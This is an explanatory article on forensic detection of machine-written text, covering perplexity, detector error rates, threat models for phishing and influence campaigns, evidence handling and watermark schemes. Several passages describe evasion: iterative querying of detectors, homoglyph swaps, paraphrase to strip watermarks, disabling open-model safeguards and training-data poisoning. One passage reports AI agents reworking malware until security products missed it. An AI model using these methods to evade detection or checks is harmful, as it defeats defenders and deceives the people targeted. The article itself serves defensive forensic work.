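# Detecting LLM-generated text in forensics and information security: attribution, disinformation and social engineering

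## What is asked about a suspect text, and how language models write

The aim of forensic work on machine-generated text is to establish the origin of text that a large language model (LLM) may have produced. An LLM is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to continue a passage piece by piece. Police experts do this forensic work, as do social media platforms looking for covert propaganda and security teams sorting fraudulent from genuine email.

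Suppose a clerk in a company's accounts department receives a fluent, polite email in the finance director's name, asking the clerk to pay a supplier's overdue invoice today into a new bank account. An investigator may face five questions about the email: whether a machine wrote it, which model was used, who operated the model, what the message is for, and whether it is true, meaning that the invoice exists and the supplier has changed banks.

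These questions have to be answered separately. Even if an LLM wrote the email, the director may have typed three lines into a writing assistant and sent the result. An investigator who can name the model still may not know who used it, because a great many people use the same one. If the operator turns out to be someone in the company's own IT department, the message may be an attack or an authorised exercise to test the staff. A fraudster can also build the request around a real overdue invoice, so that everything in it is true except the account number. A person can write the same fraudulent message without an LLM.

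Whether a machine wrote a text depends partly on the definition. Crothers, Japkowicz and Viktor (2022), in *Machine Generated Text*, count any natural-language text that a machine has produced, modified or extended. On that definition, the director's own draft becomes machine-generated once a model has polished it. Geng and Poibeau (2025), in *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text*, object that researchers have no consistent definition of their target, and that in practice detectors probably target the text that models produce from common, direct prompts, which is only part of what models can write.

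Experiments support the distinction between whether a machine wrote a text and whether the text is true. In *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) had a language model extend CNN stories with short answers to questions about them, labelled the answers true or false, and trained a classifier to tell the two apart, which it did with 71 percent accuracy. They then reversed some statements in New York Times articles by adding or deleting negations. The classifier's accuracy was 53 percent with two changes per article, about the same as guessing, and 65 percent with ten. Yet such a classifier could detect a single machine-written sentence in a human article with high accuracy. Their explanation is that people's style changes when they lie, while a model's style stays the same whether its output is true or false. Human readers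 did better when they could consult outside sources, and it would be sensible for the clerk to do the same by phoning the supplier.

### Detection, attribution and characterization

The most widely used vocabulary for these questions has three terms: detection, attribution and characterization. In *A Survey of AI-generated Text Forensic Systems*, Kumarage, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) define each as a function that takes a text and returns a label. Detection returns "AI-generated" or "human", attribution returns one of *k* known models, and characterization returns "malicious" or "non-malicious" intent. They concede that reading intent directly from a text is ambitious for now, and they mostly review work that might lead to it, such as automated fact-checking.

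The scheme has no category for identifying the operator. The closest it comes is a remark that distinguishing proprietary from open-source model families could help an analyst infer the budget and expertise behind an influence campaign, which would not identify who ran it. It has no category for truth either. Fact-checking appears only as a step towards judging intent, which is an awkward fit because fraudsters can use true statements and people can say false things by mistake.

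The three words are also older than the survey, and "attribution" has changed its meaning. DARPA's *Uncovering the Who, Why, and How Behind Manipulated Media* (2019) announced Semantic Forensics, a programme of the US defence research agency covering text, images, audio and video. In that programme, attribution meant inferring whether an item came from a purported organisation or individual. For the email, this would mean testing whether it came from the finance director, whereas in the survey it means naming the LLM. The two tasks need different evidence, so it helps to call the first *operator attribution* and the second *model attribution*.

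*Authorship Attribution in the Era of LLMs* (Huang, Chen and Shu, 2024) adds a category for text that a human and an LLM wrote together, which the three-part scheme lacks. Such text is probably the usual case in an office.

### How a model produces text

An LLM works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given all the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. A sampling procedure picks one of them and adds it to the text, and the model computes a fresh set of probabilities for the position after that. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

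p(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

where the bar means "given". A setting called temperature governs how often the procedure picks unlikely tokens. The model first computes a raw score *u* for each token, and the sampler turns the scores into probabilities in proportion to exp(*u*/*T*), where *T* is the temperature. Suppose only two tokens are in play, with probabilities of 80 and 20 percent at *T* = 1. At *T* = 0.5 they become about 94 and 6 percent, and at *T* = 2 about 67 and 33.

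Most systems also cut off the unlikely end of the list. Top-*k* sampling keeps only the *k* most probable tokens. Nucleus sampling, or top-*p*, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*, so the set is larger when the probability is spread over more tokens. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues introduced nucleus sampling in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) and showed why a cut is necessary. They gave GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the opening of a story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. A search for the most probable continuation got stuck repeating the name of a Mexican university. Sampling from the full list produced nonsense about cattle called "Bolivian Cavalleros". The full list causes trouble because its tail contains tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together come up too often.

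### Log-probability and perplexity

The same probabilities can score a text that already exists. Suppose the words "Please pay the invoice today" follow the greeting in the suspect email, that each word is one token, and that a model assigns them these invented probabilities:

| Token | Probability, given everything before it | Log-probability (base 2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Please | 1/2 | −1 |
| pay | 1/4 | −2 |
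| the | 1/2 | −1 |
| invoice | 1/8 | −3 |
| today | 1/4 | −2 |

The product is 1/512. Multiplying hundreds of such fractions gives unmanageably small numbers, so analysts add their logarithms instead. The log-probability of the phrase is −9, or −1.8 per token. Perplexity is 2 raised to the negative of that average, which here is 2^1.8, or about 3.5. The model was roughly as uncertain at each step as if it were choosing among 3.5 equally likely tokens.

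Now replace "today" with "forthwith", and let the model give that word a probability of 1/1,024. The total falls to −17, the average to −3.4, and perplexity rises to about 10.6. One odd word has tripled it. (In a passage of several hundred tokens a single word matters far less, which is one reason short messages are hard to judge.)

Perplexity depends on the model that does the scoring. An investigator seldom knows which model wrote the text, if any did, so they have to score it with a substitute model.

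### Why the process leaves traces

People sometimes use unlikely tokens that nucleus sampling excludes. *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with a short calculation. If each token a person writes has probability *p* of falling inside the nucleus, a human text of *n* tokens stays inside it throughout with probability *p*ⁿ. For *p* = 0.96 and 200 tokens, that is about 3 in 10,000, whereas text from a nucleus sampler always stays inside. The calculation treats tokens as independent and assumes that the examiner knows where the generator made its cut, so real cases are less clear.

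Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush (2019), in *GLTR*, measured the effect with a tool that colours each word by its rank in a model's predictions. Words outside GPT-2's top 100 predictions were 2.41 times as frequent in human texts as in generated ones. Student volunteers correctly told human from generated passages 54 percent of the time without the colours and 72 percent of the time with them.

Text sampled with the tail left in place can also be detected. A model learns only from human text, but when it generates, it has to continue its own output, including any odd choices. Zellers and colleagues found that fully random samples drifted further from human language as they grew longer, with perplexity rising above that of human writing. Detection was hardest at an intermediate cut, with *p* between 0.94 and 0.98.

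*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's account of how it released GPT-2, shows how much cutting the token list affects detection. A simple classifier that counted words and word pairs identified the largest version's output with 74 percent accuracy when the sampler used the whole list at temperature 1, and with 93 percent accuracy when it used only the top 40 tokens.

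These measurements come from 2019, and developers now train their models further to follow instructions and reason. An experiment in *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025) suggests that this training does not remove the traces. It ran one detector on 600 texts from eight variants of OLMo-3-7B, a model whose developers publish checkpoints from every stage of training. The detector caught the base model with 97.33 percent accuracy and some of the further-trained variants with 100 percent. The suggested reason is that later training narrows the range of what a model writes, so its output varies less than human prose. The experiment covered only one family of small models, and nobody was trying to evade detection, so it would be rash to assume that the percentages hold for the strongest current models.

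A trace of this kind is also not exclusive to machines. A person who writes a stock payment reminder produces predictable text too.

### True and false positives

A detector usually returns a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a text is flagged. Two rates describe the detector's performance at that threshold. The *true positive rate* is the share of machine-generated texts that it flags, and the *false positive rate* is the share of human-written texts that it flags. If a detector flags 900 of 1,000 machine-generated emails and 20 of 1,000 human-written ones, its true positive rate is 90 percent and its false positive rate is 2 percent. Lowering the threshold catches more machine-generated text but also wrongly flags more human writing.

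A single accuracy figure doesn't show this trade-off. The detector above is 94 percent accurate on that test, but a detector that catches 88 percent of the machine texts and wrongly flags none of the human ones is also 94 percent accurate. The second is much better for an investigator about to accuse somebody.

A detector can be useful even with a low true positive rate. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute, whose results Solaiman and colleagues include, fine-tuned GPT-2 on extremist writing and ran the detector built into Grover, a news-writing model, on its output. The detector missed most of the machine text but almost always labelled human text correctly. The researchers concluded that if the detector flags even one or two percent of a network's posts, there is reason to suspect a language model. That holds only if the false positive rate is well below one percent, because at one percent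 an entirely human network would produce about as many flags. How strongly an investigator should suspect machine text after a flag also depends on its base rate, meaning how common it was to begin with.

### From authorship studies to forensics

Stylometry, the statistical study of writing style, is much older than LLMs, and the work described here considered only human authors. Schuster and colleagues trace it to Mosteller and Wallace, who in 1963 used word counts to predict who had written certain historical documents. Later researchers used similar methods to unmask cybercriminals on anonymous forums. Huang and colleagues list forensic uses that include investigating murders disguised as suicides.

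In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2 but released only the smallest of its four versions, citing the risk of fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse. It released the largest nine months later, along with a detector that recognised its output with about 95 percent accuracy. In May 2019, Zellers and colleagues presented Grover, which could write a whole news article from a headline and could also serve as a detector. After training on several thousand examples of Grover's output, it identified Grover's articles with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 73 percent for the best other detector. Accuracy was around 78 percent when only 16 to 256 of the training examples came from the generator being detected and the rest came from a smaller Grover.

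Detection became a security problem, as well as a task of sorting labelled texts into two groups, because it involved an opponent. Zellers and colleagues described a contest between an adversary, who wants the text to pass as real, and a verifier, who sees few examples of that adversary's work. They borrowed threat modelling from computer security, setting out who the attacker is and what they can do, and Crothers and colleagues later organised much of their survey around it. Gehrmann and colleagues called for "forensic techniques" in June 2019, and DARPA's programme followed in September.

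The older field of authorship analysis moved towards the same problem. PAN, a workshop series on digital text forensics, has run competitions since 2007. *Overview of PAN 2026* (Bevendorff, Fröbe et al., 2026) describes PAN's AI-detection contest, which began in 2024, as the successor to a long series on authorship verification, the task of deciding whether a particular person wrote a text. In the 2025 edition, one group of participants disguised machine text to break the detectors that another group had built.

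Solaiman and colleagues at OpenAI argued from the start that if models came to match the distribution of human writing, no detection method that looks only at content could work. They expected platforms to rely on metadata instead, such as how long a text took to write, how many accounts share an internet address, and who is connected to whom.

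## Deciding which threat is in view and whether authorship matters

Before testing a text, an investigator has to decide what harm it could do and whether knowing who or what wrote it would help prevent that harm. Threat modelling, which detection researchers borrowed from computer security, is a way to make that decision.

### Shostack's four questions

Adam Shostack, a security engineer, reduced threat modelling to four plain questions, and Crothers and colleagues used them to study the misuse of machine-generated text:

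1. What are we working on?
2. What can go wrong?
3. What are we going to do about it?
4. Did we do a good job?

The email to the accounts clerk targets the company's procedure for changing a supplier's bank details. A fraudster who knows about the invoice could persuade one employee to redirect the payment. To prevent this, the company could require a phone call to a number already on file and approval from a second person. It could test these checks by sending its own staff a fake request. The company can do all of this without knowing whether an LLM wrote the email.

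The second question needs a specific answer, and "someone with an LLM" is too vague to defend against. Crothers and colleagues give the equally vague example of a thief who wants your money. You need better locks if the thief has lockpicks, but a second login step if the thief has found your banking password.

### How attackers use generated text

Crothers and colleagues sort misuse into four groups: malware and social engineering, online influence campaigns, passing off a machine's writing as one's own, and spam and harassment. Authorship is the whole issue in the third group, which covers essays, scientific papers and job applications, because a student who hands in a model's essay, for example, may have broken a rule simply by using the model. In the other groups, the harm would be much the same if people had written every word, although the writing would cost the attacker more.

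**Phishing and scams.** A criminal uses email, text messages or chat to get someone to pay money, open a file or give up a password. A model can write a different message for every target, which weakens filters that look for repeated wording. The message must still carry a payload, such as a link to the same fraudulent website or, in the clerk's case, the new account number. Crothers and colleagues expected the payload to remain a stable target for detection as wording became more varied. A text detector would only give an email filter one more signal.

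The forecast that language models would help phishing grow and target people better has largely come true. The FBI's annual report for 2025 had a section on AI fraud for the first time, with 22,364 complaints and nearly $893 million in losses, according to CU Times' *New FBI Report Shows Internet Crimes Continued to Soar in 2025* (2026). These totals cover AI fraud in general, so they do not measure phishing text. The FBI also warned that chat generators can quickly write official-sounding emails in a chief executive's name. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a Russian espionage group whose automated workflows registered domains, sent phishing emails and watched for successful break-ins.

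**Hijacked accounts.** An attacker breaks into someone's account and gives a model the owner's old messages so it can imitate how the owner writes to friends. The friends receive a malicious link, and any who open it may lose their accounts too. The attack works because people trust messages from someone they know. Crothers and colleagues suggested running a detector on the recipient's device, to keep messages private, and showing a warning after several high scores. That would now produce many false alarms about friends who use writing assistants. The researchers also recommend a second login step, which protects the account whether a person or a model writes the messages.

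This forecast has come true only in part. The American Hospital Association (2025) relayed an FBI alert about people posing as senior US officials in texts and AI-generated voice messages. They wanted access to personal accounts, from which they could target other people. Anthropic found an operator who had cloned an activist's account and held live conversations with the activist's contacts inside Iran. Neither case involved a message that spread from account to account by itself.

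In a **political influence campaign**, a government or party tries to change what a public believes by attacking social media platforms and distorting the impression they give of what other people think. Crothers and colleagues argued that researchers worried too much about fake news articles and too little about comments. Many people share articles without reading them, and one article can circulate widely, so writing thousands more adds little. They expected propagandists to use models to generate large numbers of comments, and to use writing assistants to save time in the newsroom.

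The newsroom forecast was right. Anthropic found a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, using Claude to turn local news and opposition posts into Russian-language articles. The forecast about articles was less accurate. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and more than 250 fake accounts on X commented on them. Most of the articles drew little engagement, as Crothers and colleagues would have predicted. But the agency also designed them to raise the sites' search rankings, and a large number of articles may help with that even if nobody reads them.

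A platform can use detection, together with account creation times, phone numbers and internet addresses, to help group accounts that may belong to one operator. Crothers and colleagues warn against relying on detection alone. About a third of internet users aged 16 to 64 had used an online translator in the previous week, and a translated opinion is still the user's own.

**Commercial influence campaigns.** Sellers who want to promote a product or damage a competitor's, and firms that sell them fake reviews, target marketplaces and review sites. A marketplace could run a detector on its reviews, but it can also look for odd purchases and accounts created at similar times. Those checks work however well the reviews are written. Commercial and political campaigns have become harder to tell apart since 2022. For example, the French agency's sites took different political sides depending on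 who was paying.

Some attackers flood a site with comments to drown out other voices or exhaust the people who have to read submissions. One researcher used GPT-2 to write 55.3 percent of the comments on a US federal consultation website, then withdrew them. A bot trained on posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum, produced about a tenth of one board's activity in a day. The first defence is to stop programs from posting. Detectors can help afterwards, especially if the defender combines many short comments from one user or address range, because longer samples are easier to judge. Crothers and colleagues predicted that every platform that accepts text would receive more and more machine writing, and this has happened, though much of it comes from ordinary users.

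An attacker who can add to a model's training data may poison it to create a blind spot, for example so that a spam filter lets certain messages through. Researchers have used GPT-2 to write fake threat reports that could mislead cyber-defence systems. A developer could use detection to screen data before training, and access logs to find out who had changed it.

A related attack now targets chatbots that look things up. Jessica Brandt's *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated falsehoods from a Russia-linked fake video about a candidate in the 2026 US midterms. *Fake Think Tanks, AI Influence Campaigns, and the Outbreak Nobody Is Watching* (Orr Bueno, 2026) describes a fake American think tank that published more than 100 reports in little more than a week, apparently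 to influence search engines and AI assistants. A chatbot can repeat such material without having trained on it, so screening the training data would not be enough.

### What the attacker controls

The evidence available also depends on the attacker's tools. A person who uses a hosted chatbot leaves the most evidence, because the company holds the account details, prompts and outputs, and may have watermarked the text. Anthropic can sometimes see a campaign while its operators are still planning it, but it can't see what happens after the material is published and relies on platforms' data and public research for that. Account records can mislead. Operators used foreign phone numbers and rotated accounts, and one group of criminals used a victim's stolen access key for about three weeks. Style is even weaker evidence, since some operators gave Claude lists of banned words and told it to remove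 the usual signs of automated text.

An attacker who runs an open-weight model on their own computers leaves no records with a model provider and can switch off the model's safeguards. Kumarage and colleagues point out that watermarks need the cooperation of whoever develops or hosts the model, so they are unlikely to help. *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026) reported that Iran, China and groups in Israel had used Chinese open models to set up networks of fake accounts and post from them, in most cases with the safeguards off. The platforms still have records of those accounts. The text may also be informative, because an analyst who guesses the right model can download it and use it to score the text.

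The law firm Mishcon de Reya cautions in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* that skilled attackers may choose open models to avoid monitoring, so a provider's reports probably over-represent careless attackers.

Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on chosen examples, removes more of the evidence in the text. An attacker could fine-tune a model on a community's posts or a finance director's sent mail to bring its output closer to that style. The Middlebury researchers' detector missed most of the text from their fine-tuned GPT-2. But some traces can survive, and Kumarage and colleagues cite work that identified the original model behind fine-tuned versions.

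Perhaps few attackers will go this far. NCSC, the UK's national cyber security agency, judges that most threat groups, apart from the most capable, will use or repurpose commercial and open-source models. But that assessment is about hacking, and fine-tuning a small model to copy someone's style is much easier than building a system to break into networks.

The hardest case for a text detector is an attacker who can query it repeatedly, rewriting a draft and checking the score until it passes. Anthropic watched the Russian espionage group do this with malware. The group's AI agents checked whether security products detected its tools, then modified and rebuilt them until none did. Text should be at least as easy to rework, since it doesn't have to run. A low score from that detector then means almost nothing, although a detector the attacker cannot query may still work. The payload, the accounts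 and the timing of posts remain as evidence. Anyone with a free chatbot and a public detection website can carry out this attack by hand, without a state's resources.

### Is authorship worth testing?

People who favour testing argue that machine authorship can reveal scale and coordination. Older bot farms were easier to detect because they repeated themselves, but AI has weakened that signal, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* (2026). A different pattern may have replaced repetition. *Amplification to Synthesis* (2026) compared posts from influence campaigns in 2016 and 2024. The earlier campaign mostly reproduced existing posts, while the later one consisted largely of original posts that were close in meaning but shared little wording. The study calls this pattern a possible footprint of generative AI.

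The pattern also has an innocent explanation. Supporters who have read the same talking points may make the same argument in their own words, and much else changed online between 2016 and 2024. A detector could help separate the two explanations. If most posts in a suspicious group are machine-written and most other posts on the subject are not, the group is less likely to be a spontaneous movement.

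The opposing view is that so many ordinary people write with AI that its use reveals little about them. Geng and Poibeau expect human writing to converge on the style of LLMs and want detection to focus on substance, for example through fact-checking. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026) records how 99 people worked with models on more than 350 texts and argues that authorship can differ from one token to the next. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) objects that detectors perpetuate an outdated idea of machines as substitutes for writers. That criticism concerns how intellectual work is judged, and it applies less when the task is to catch someone impersonating a finance director.

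The strength of the objection depends on how common AI-assisted writing has become. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million web pages for *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. After correcting for detector errors, they estimate that about 24 percent of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share was 11.6 percent on the best-connected sites and 27.5 percent on the least connected. They also cite an audit of 186,000 US newspaper articles from summer 2025, which detected AI use in roughly 9 percent.

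Studies of other kinds of writing report similar or higher figures. *Analysis of Potential Generative AI Use in Abstracts of KAKENHI-Funded Projects* (2026), a study of Japanese research grants, used a classifier that flagged 19.2 percent of project abstracts from 2026. The figure for 2022 was close to zero, which suggests that false positives account for little of the 2026 total. Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate of more than 40 percent for long LinkedIn posts in *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*.

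A flag is weaker evidence of an automated campaign in places where these shares are higher. Where 40 percent of ordinary posts are machine-written, even a perfect detector would flag posts from a fully automated campaign only 2.5 times as often as ordinary ones, compared with 100 times as often when the share was 1 percent.

High output is also less suspicious than it used to be. Wu and colleagues scored 995,629 LinkedIn posts and found that the fifth of users with the highest AI scores wrote longer posts and posted more often, 5.3 times in nine months compared with 3.9 times for the lowest fifth. But only 1.6 percent of the highest fifth's posts were about politics, compared with 5.9 percent of the lowest fifth's. A cluster of machine-written political posts may therefore be more unusual than the overall share of machine-written posts suggests, at least on LinkedIn.

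Behavioural analysis examines accounts together. In simulations for *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026), adding 80 opposing AI agents to a debate about capitalism raised the share of opinion against capitalism by 33.2 percent, although each message looked natural. Detectors that judge one message at a time miss this kind of coordination, and *TeleTwin* (2026) reports that they are also unreliable on short social media posts in several languages.

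Official advice on AI-enabled attacks also focuses on behaviour. On December 5, 2026, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had targeted government, law enforcement and other critical sectors since at least October. It advised organisations to look for suspicious network activity, fix vulnerabilities and prevent unauthorised access (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). It also listed 102 internet addresses and advised having a human approve payments (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*). The warning mainly concerns break-ins, so it is weak evidence about text detection, but the advice on payments would protect the clerk.

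Attackers can fake behaviour as well. Anthropic found a commercial platform, aimed mainly at Malaysian voters, that ran about a thousand fake accounts on X. Its software made each account look real for a while before using it, and regularly changed the account's internet address. An investigator who ignores the text gives up a signal that might expose such a network.

On balance, behaviour is a better starting point than authorship for most of these threats. Authorship is worth testing when a rule forbids machine writing, when a group of texts can be compared with ordinary writing from the same place, or when identifying the model could lead to a provider with records.

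| Threat | Question to ask first | What machine authorship would add |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phishing or a fraudulent payment request | Does the supposed sender confirm the request through another channel? | Very little |
| Messages from a hijacked account | Does the owner still control the account? | A reason to check, if the owner does not normally write with AI |
| Political influence campaign | Does one operator run accounts that pose as independent people? | Support, if the share is well above that in comparable posts |
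| Fake reviews | Did the reviewer buy and use the product? | Support across many reviews, little for a single one |
| Flood of public comments | Does a real person stand behind each comment? | Help in finding batches from one program |
| Poisoned training data | Where did the data come from, and who changed it? | A reason to inspect or exclude items |
| Essay or application under a no-AI rule | Did the writer use a model in a way the rule forbids? | Direct evidence of a breach, though not proof of how the writer used the model |

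## Collecting the text and the traces that come with it

An investigator who decides to test authorship should first secure the text in its original form. Much of the best evidence about origin is in message headers, account records, leaked instructions and watermarks rather than in style, and careless handling can destroy most of it before anyone runs a detector.

### Securing the original

An accounts clerk who receives a suspicious email should save it as a file, or leave it in the mailbox for the security team to export, rather than forward it. Forwarding usually creates a new message with the clerk's headers in place of the originals. Headers are the normally hidden lines that record the sender, the reply address and the servers a message passed through. An attacker can forge some of these lines, but not the ones that the company's own server adds on receipt. Many mail systems also sign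 outgoing messages, and the signature stops verifying if anyone changes the words.

Headers may make it unnecessary to find out whether a model wrote the email, although they do not show this. If the message supposedly from the finance director came from a domain registered last week, the clerk already knows not to pay.

For a document, the investigator needs the file and any edit history the word processor kept. Sentences that appear slowly in the history and change along the way suggest drafting. Six hundred words that appear in one step show only that someone pasted them, perhaps from their own notes.

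Web pages can disappear within days. In *Propaganda Forensics*, Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026) studied a network of fake French news sites that were already going offline during collection. They could collect only the 2,646 articles, from 84 sites, that they could still reach. Anyone who finds such a site should save the page's source code as well as a screenshot, and note the address, the account name and the time.

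The investigator should also keep a chain of custody, a record of who collected each item, when and how, and who has held it since. To detect changes to a file, investigators usually compute a hash, a short code based on the file's contents that changes if even one character does. If the stored original still gives the same hash months later, nobody has altered it. The investigator should run all tests on copies.

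Pasting the words into a case report drops the headers, times and edit history, and can also lose unusual characters. Mikros (2025), in *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics*, lists homoglyph substitution, which swaps letters for near-identical ones such as a Cyrillic "a" for a Latin one, among the tricks used against detectors. Retyping the text from a screenshot removes this sign of tampering. Translation does more damage because it replaces every word the writer or model chose. If the translator is itself an LLM, the result will carry that model's traces, whoever wrote the original. Quoting only a paragraph shortens the sample that every statistical test depends on, and may cut off the opening or closing lines, where a model's comments to its user can appear.

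### Texts to compare it with

The investigator also needs other texts from the same source, such as the finance director's earlier emails and anything else the suspect account has sent. Mikros explains that authorship analysis assumes that each person has a distinctive way of writing and that it stays stable enough across texts to compare. The investigator cannot check either assumption with only one email.

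Ordinary texts by other people show what is normal for this kind of writing. They should match the suspect text in genre, language and period. Payment reminders are more predictable than personal letters, so a comparison with personal letters could make a reminder written by a person look machine-made. Language also affects accuracy. Mikros describes a study in which the same authors wrote on the same topics in English and Greek, and attribution was significantly more accurate in English.

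It is difficult to match human-written comparison texts to the period of the questioned text. Texts from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 are almost certainly human, but their topics and vocabulary may be out of date. Recent texts are a closer match, but their writers may have used AI. It is probably best to collect both and to ask the writers of the recent texts how they wrote them.

Icard and colleagues compared the fake news articles with 2,385 mainstream French press articles on similar subjects from the same twelve months. The fake articles were vaguer and quoted fewer people. But as the researchers acknowledge, the two sets differed in purpose as well as presumed authorship, so the comparison can't separate the effects of machine generation from those of propaganda. A third set, of human-written propaganda, would have helped to separate them.

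### Prompt leaks

A prompt leak is a fragment of the instructions to a model, or of its comments on them, that someone has published by mistake. Icard and colleagues sort leaks into three kinds. In what they call meta-commentary, the model comments on its task, for example by noting that the original article does not mention a politician it was supposed to discuss. In a persona leak, the text adopts an identity that the prompt probably assigned, as in "As an expert in search algorithms". The third kind is stray English in an article for French readers, ranging from whole summaries to slips such as "Toutef however", where the French word *toutefois* switches to its English equivalent partway through.

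Some of these traces are stronger evidence than others. A human journalist would have little apparent reason to end an article with a list of the instructions they had followed. But people do invent expertise, and bad human translators leave words untranslated. One example of stray English, "Subscribe to get the latest posts sent to your email", is also standard wording for a blog's subscription box, so it may have come from the page template.

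Icard and colleagues found leaks on 50 of the 84 sites, which belonged to the Russian influence operation Storm-1516. However, they used only one LLM to search for leaks and did not check its results against human judgements. An investigator can also use a model to search thousands of pages, but should read every passage it flags. A genuine leak shows that a model handled the text and may reveal what the operator wanted, but it seldom identifies the operator. The absence of leaks is weak evidence of human authorship, because a careful editor can delete one in seconds.

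### Provider records

A company that hosts a model may have logged account details, prompts, outputs, and the time and internet address of each use. An output that matches the suspect text shows that the model produced those words. The prompt can show how the person used the model, which would distinguish a director who pasted in a finished draft and asked for a spelling check from a stranger who asked for an urgent payment request in the director's name. These records lead only to an account, so investigators still have to connect the account to a person.

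Few people can see these records. The provider can search them, as Anthropic and OpenAI do when they investigate influence campaigns. Account holders can often export their own chats, and an employer may have access to chats on a company account. Police generally need a court order or a similar legal demand, which takes longer when the provider is abroad. The clerk's company has no right to search a stranger's account, but it can report the abuse to the provider and ask the police to act. It should do both early, before the provider deletes any records.

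Investigators may find that an AI company has no record of a prompt or its output. The EU's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) makes logging optional and creates no general commitment to log, monitor or keep prompts. If a company keeps logs so that people can check a text's origin, the code limits them to outputs and gives users control over what is logged and for how long. Companies may keep chat histories and security records for other reasons, under their own policies.

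A privately run open-weight model leaves no provider records, because the prompts never leave the attacker's computer. According to Icard and colleagues, threat analysts at Insikt Group concluded that the Storm-1516 sites used "self-hosted" versions of Meta's Llama 3. If the police can seize the computer, they may find prompts and drafts on it. If the attacker rented the hardware, the cloud company will have billing records.

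### How a watermark works

A watermark is a statistical pattern that a provider deliberately puts into text during generation and can later test for with a secret key. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from a fingerprint, which consists of traces left by the model's own characteristics.

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed a scheme that is simple enough to work through by hand. For each new token:

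1. The model computes a raw score for every possible next token, as usual.
2. The program turns the previous token into a number by a fixed rule (a hash) and uses it to start a random number generator.
3. The generator splits the vocabulary into a "green" list, which contains a share γ of the tokens, and a "red" list, which contains the rest.
4. The program adds a constant δ to the score of every green token, and the sampler chooses from the adjusted probabilities.

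If the provider mixes a secret key into the hash, only someone with the key can rebuild the lists.

The watermark builds up where the model has a real choice of words and is faint in predictable text. If the model gives "today" and "promptly" a 50 percent chance each, and only "promptly" is green, then δ = 2 raises the chance of "promptly" to about 88 percent. But if the model has just written "Barack" and gives "Obama" a 99 percent chance, the same δ lowers that chance only to about 93 percent, even when "Obama" is red and every alternative is green.

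Testing for the mark does not require the model. The examiner rebuilds the lists from the text's own tokens and counts the green ones. In unmarked text of *T* tokens, about γ*T* should be green by chance. The test measures how far the actual count, *g*, exceeds that number, in standard deviations:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

With γ = 0.5, an unmarked text of 200 tokens would have 100 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.07. If a text has 130 green tokens, z = 30/7.07 ≈ 4.2. Kirchenbauer and colleagues flag a text when z is above 4, which should falsely flag about 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts.

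Truncation weakens the evidence. If someone saved only 60 tokens of that text and the green share stayed at 65 percent, the same formula would give a z of 2.3, and roughly one unwatermarked passage in a hundred would score at least that high.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested the scheme on 200-token passages from OPT-1.3B, a small open model. The passages averaged 159.5 green tokens, and the test detected 98.4 percent of them as watermarked. The passages it missed were typically predictable text, such as text the model had memorised from a human source.

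Light editing does not remove the watermark. Changing a token can turn it red and also changes the list for the next token, so 200 adversarial edits can turn at most 400 tokens red. If a text of 1,000 tokens started out entirely green, at least 600 would stay green, and z would still be at least about 6.3. A thorough paraphrase or a translation replaces nearly all the tokens and can remove the watermark.

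Repetition can cause false alarms. If the second word of a repeated phrase happens to be green after the first, every repeat adds another green token, even in a human text. Counting each repeated sequence only once fixes this, and an examiner should find out whether a detector does so. Another option is to base the hash on several preceding tokens, as in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023). This makes accidental repeats rarer, but a single edit then affects more of the green lists.

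### SynthID-Text and its use today

Adding δ to the scores distorts the model's probabilities. SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024, instead changes how the next token is randomly chosen. As Desyatirikov (2026) describes it in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, the sampler draws several candidates from the model's own probabilities and runs a knockout tournament among them. In each round, a hash of that round's own secret key, the few preceding tokens and the candidate gives each candidate a 0 or a 1. A 1 beats a 0, and a coin toss settles ties.

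With two keys there are two rounds and four candidates. Suppose the candidates are "today", "soon", "now" and "today" again, since the sampler can draw a likely word twice. The first key gives 1 to "today" and "now" and 0 to "soon". In the first round, "today" beats "soon", while "now" ties with the other "today" and wins the random tiebreak. In the second round, the second key gives 1 to "now" and 0 to "today", so the model writes "now", which scored 1 under both keys. The detector recomputes these digits for every token in a text and averages them. The average is about one half in unmarked text and higher in marked text.

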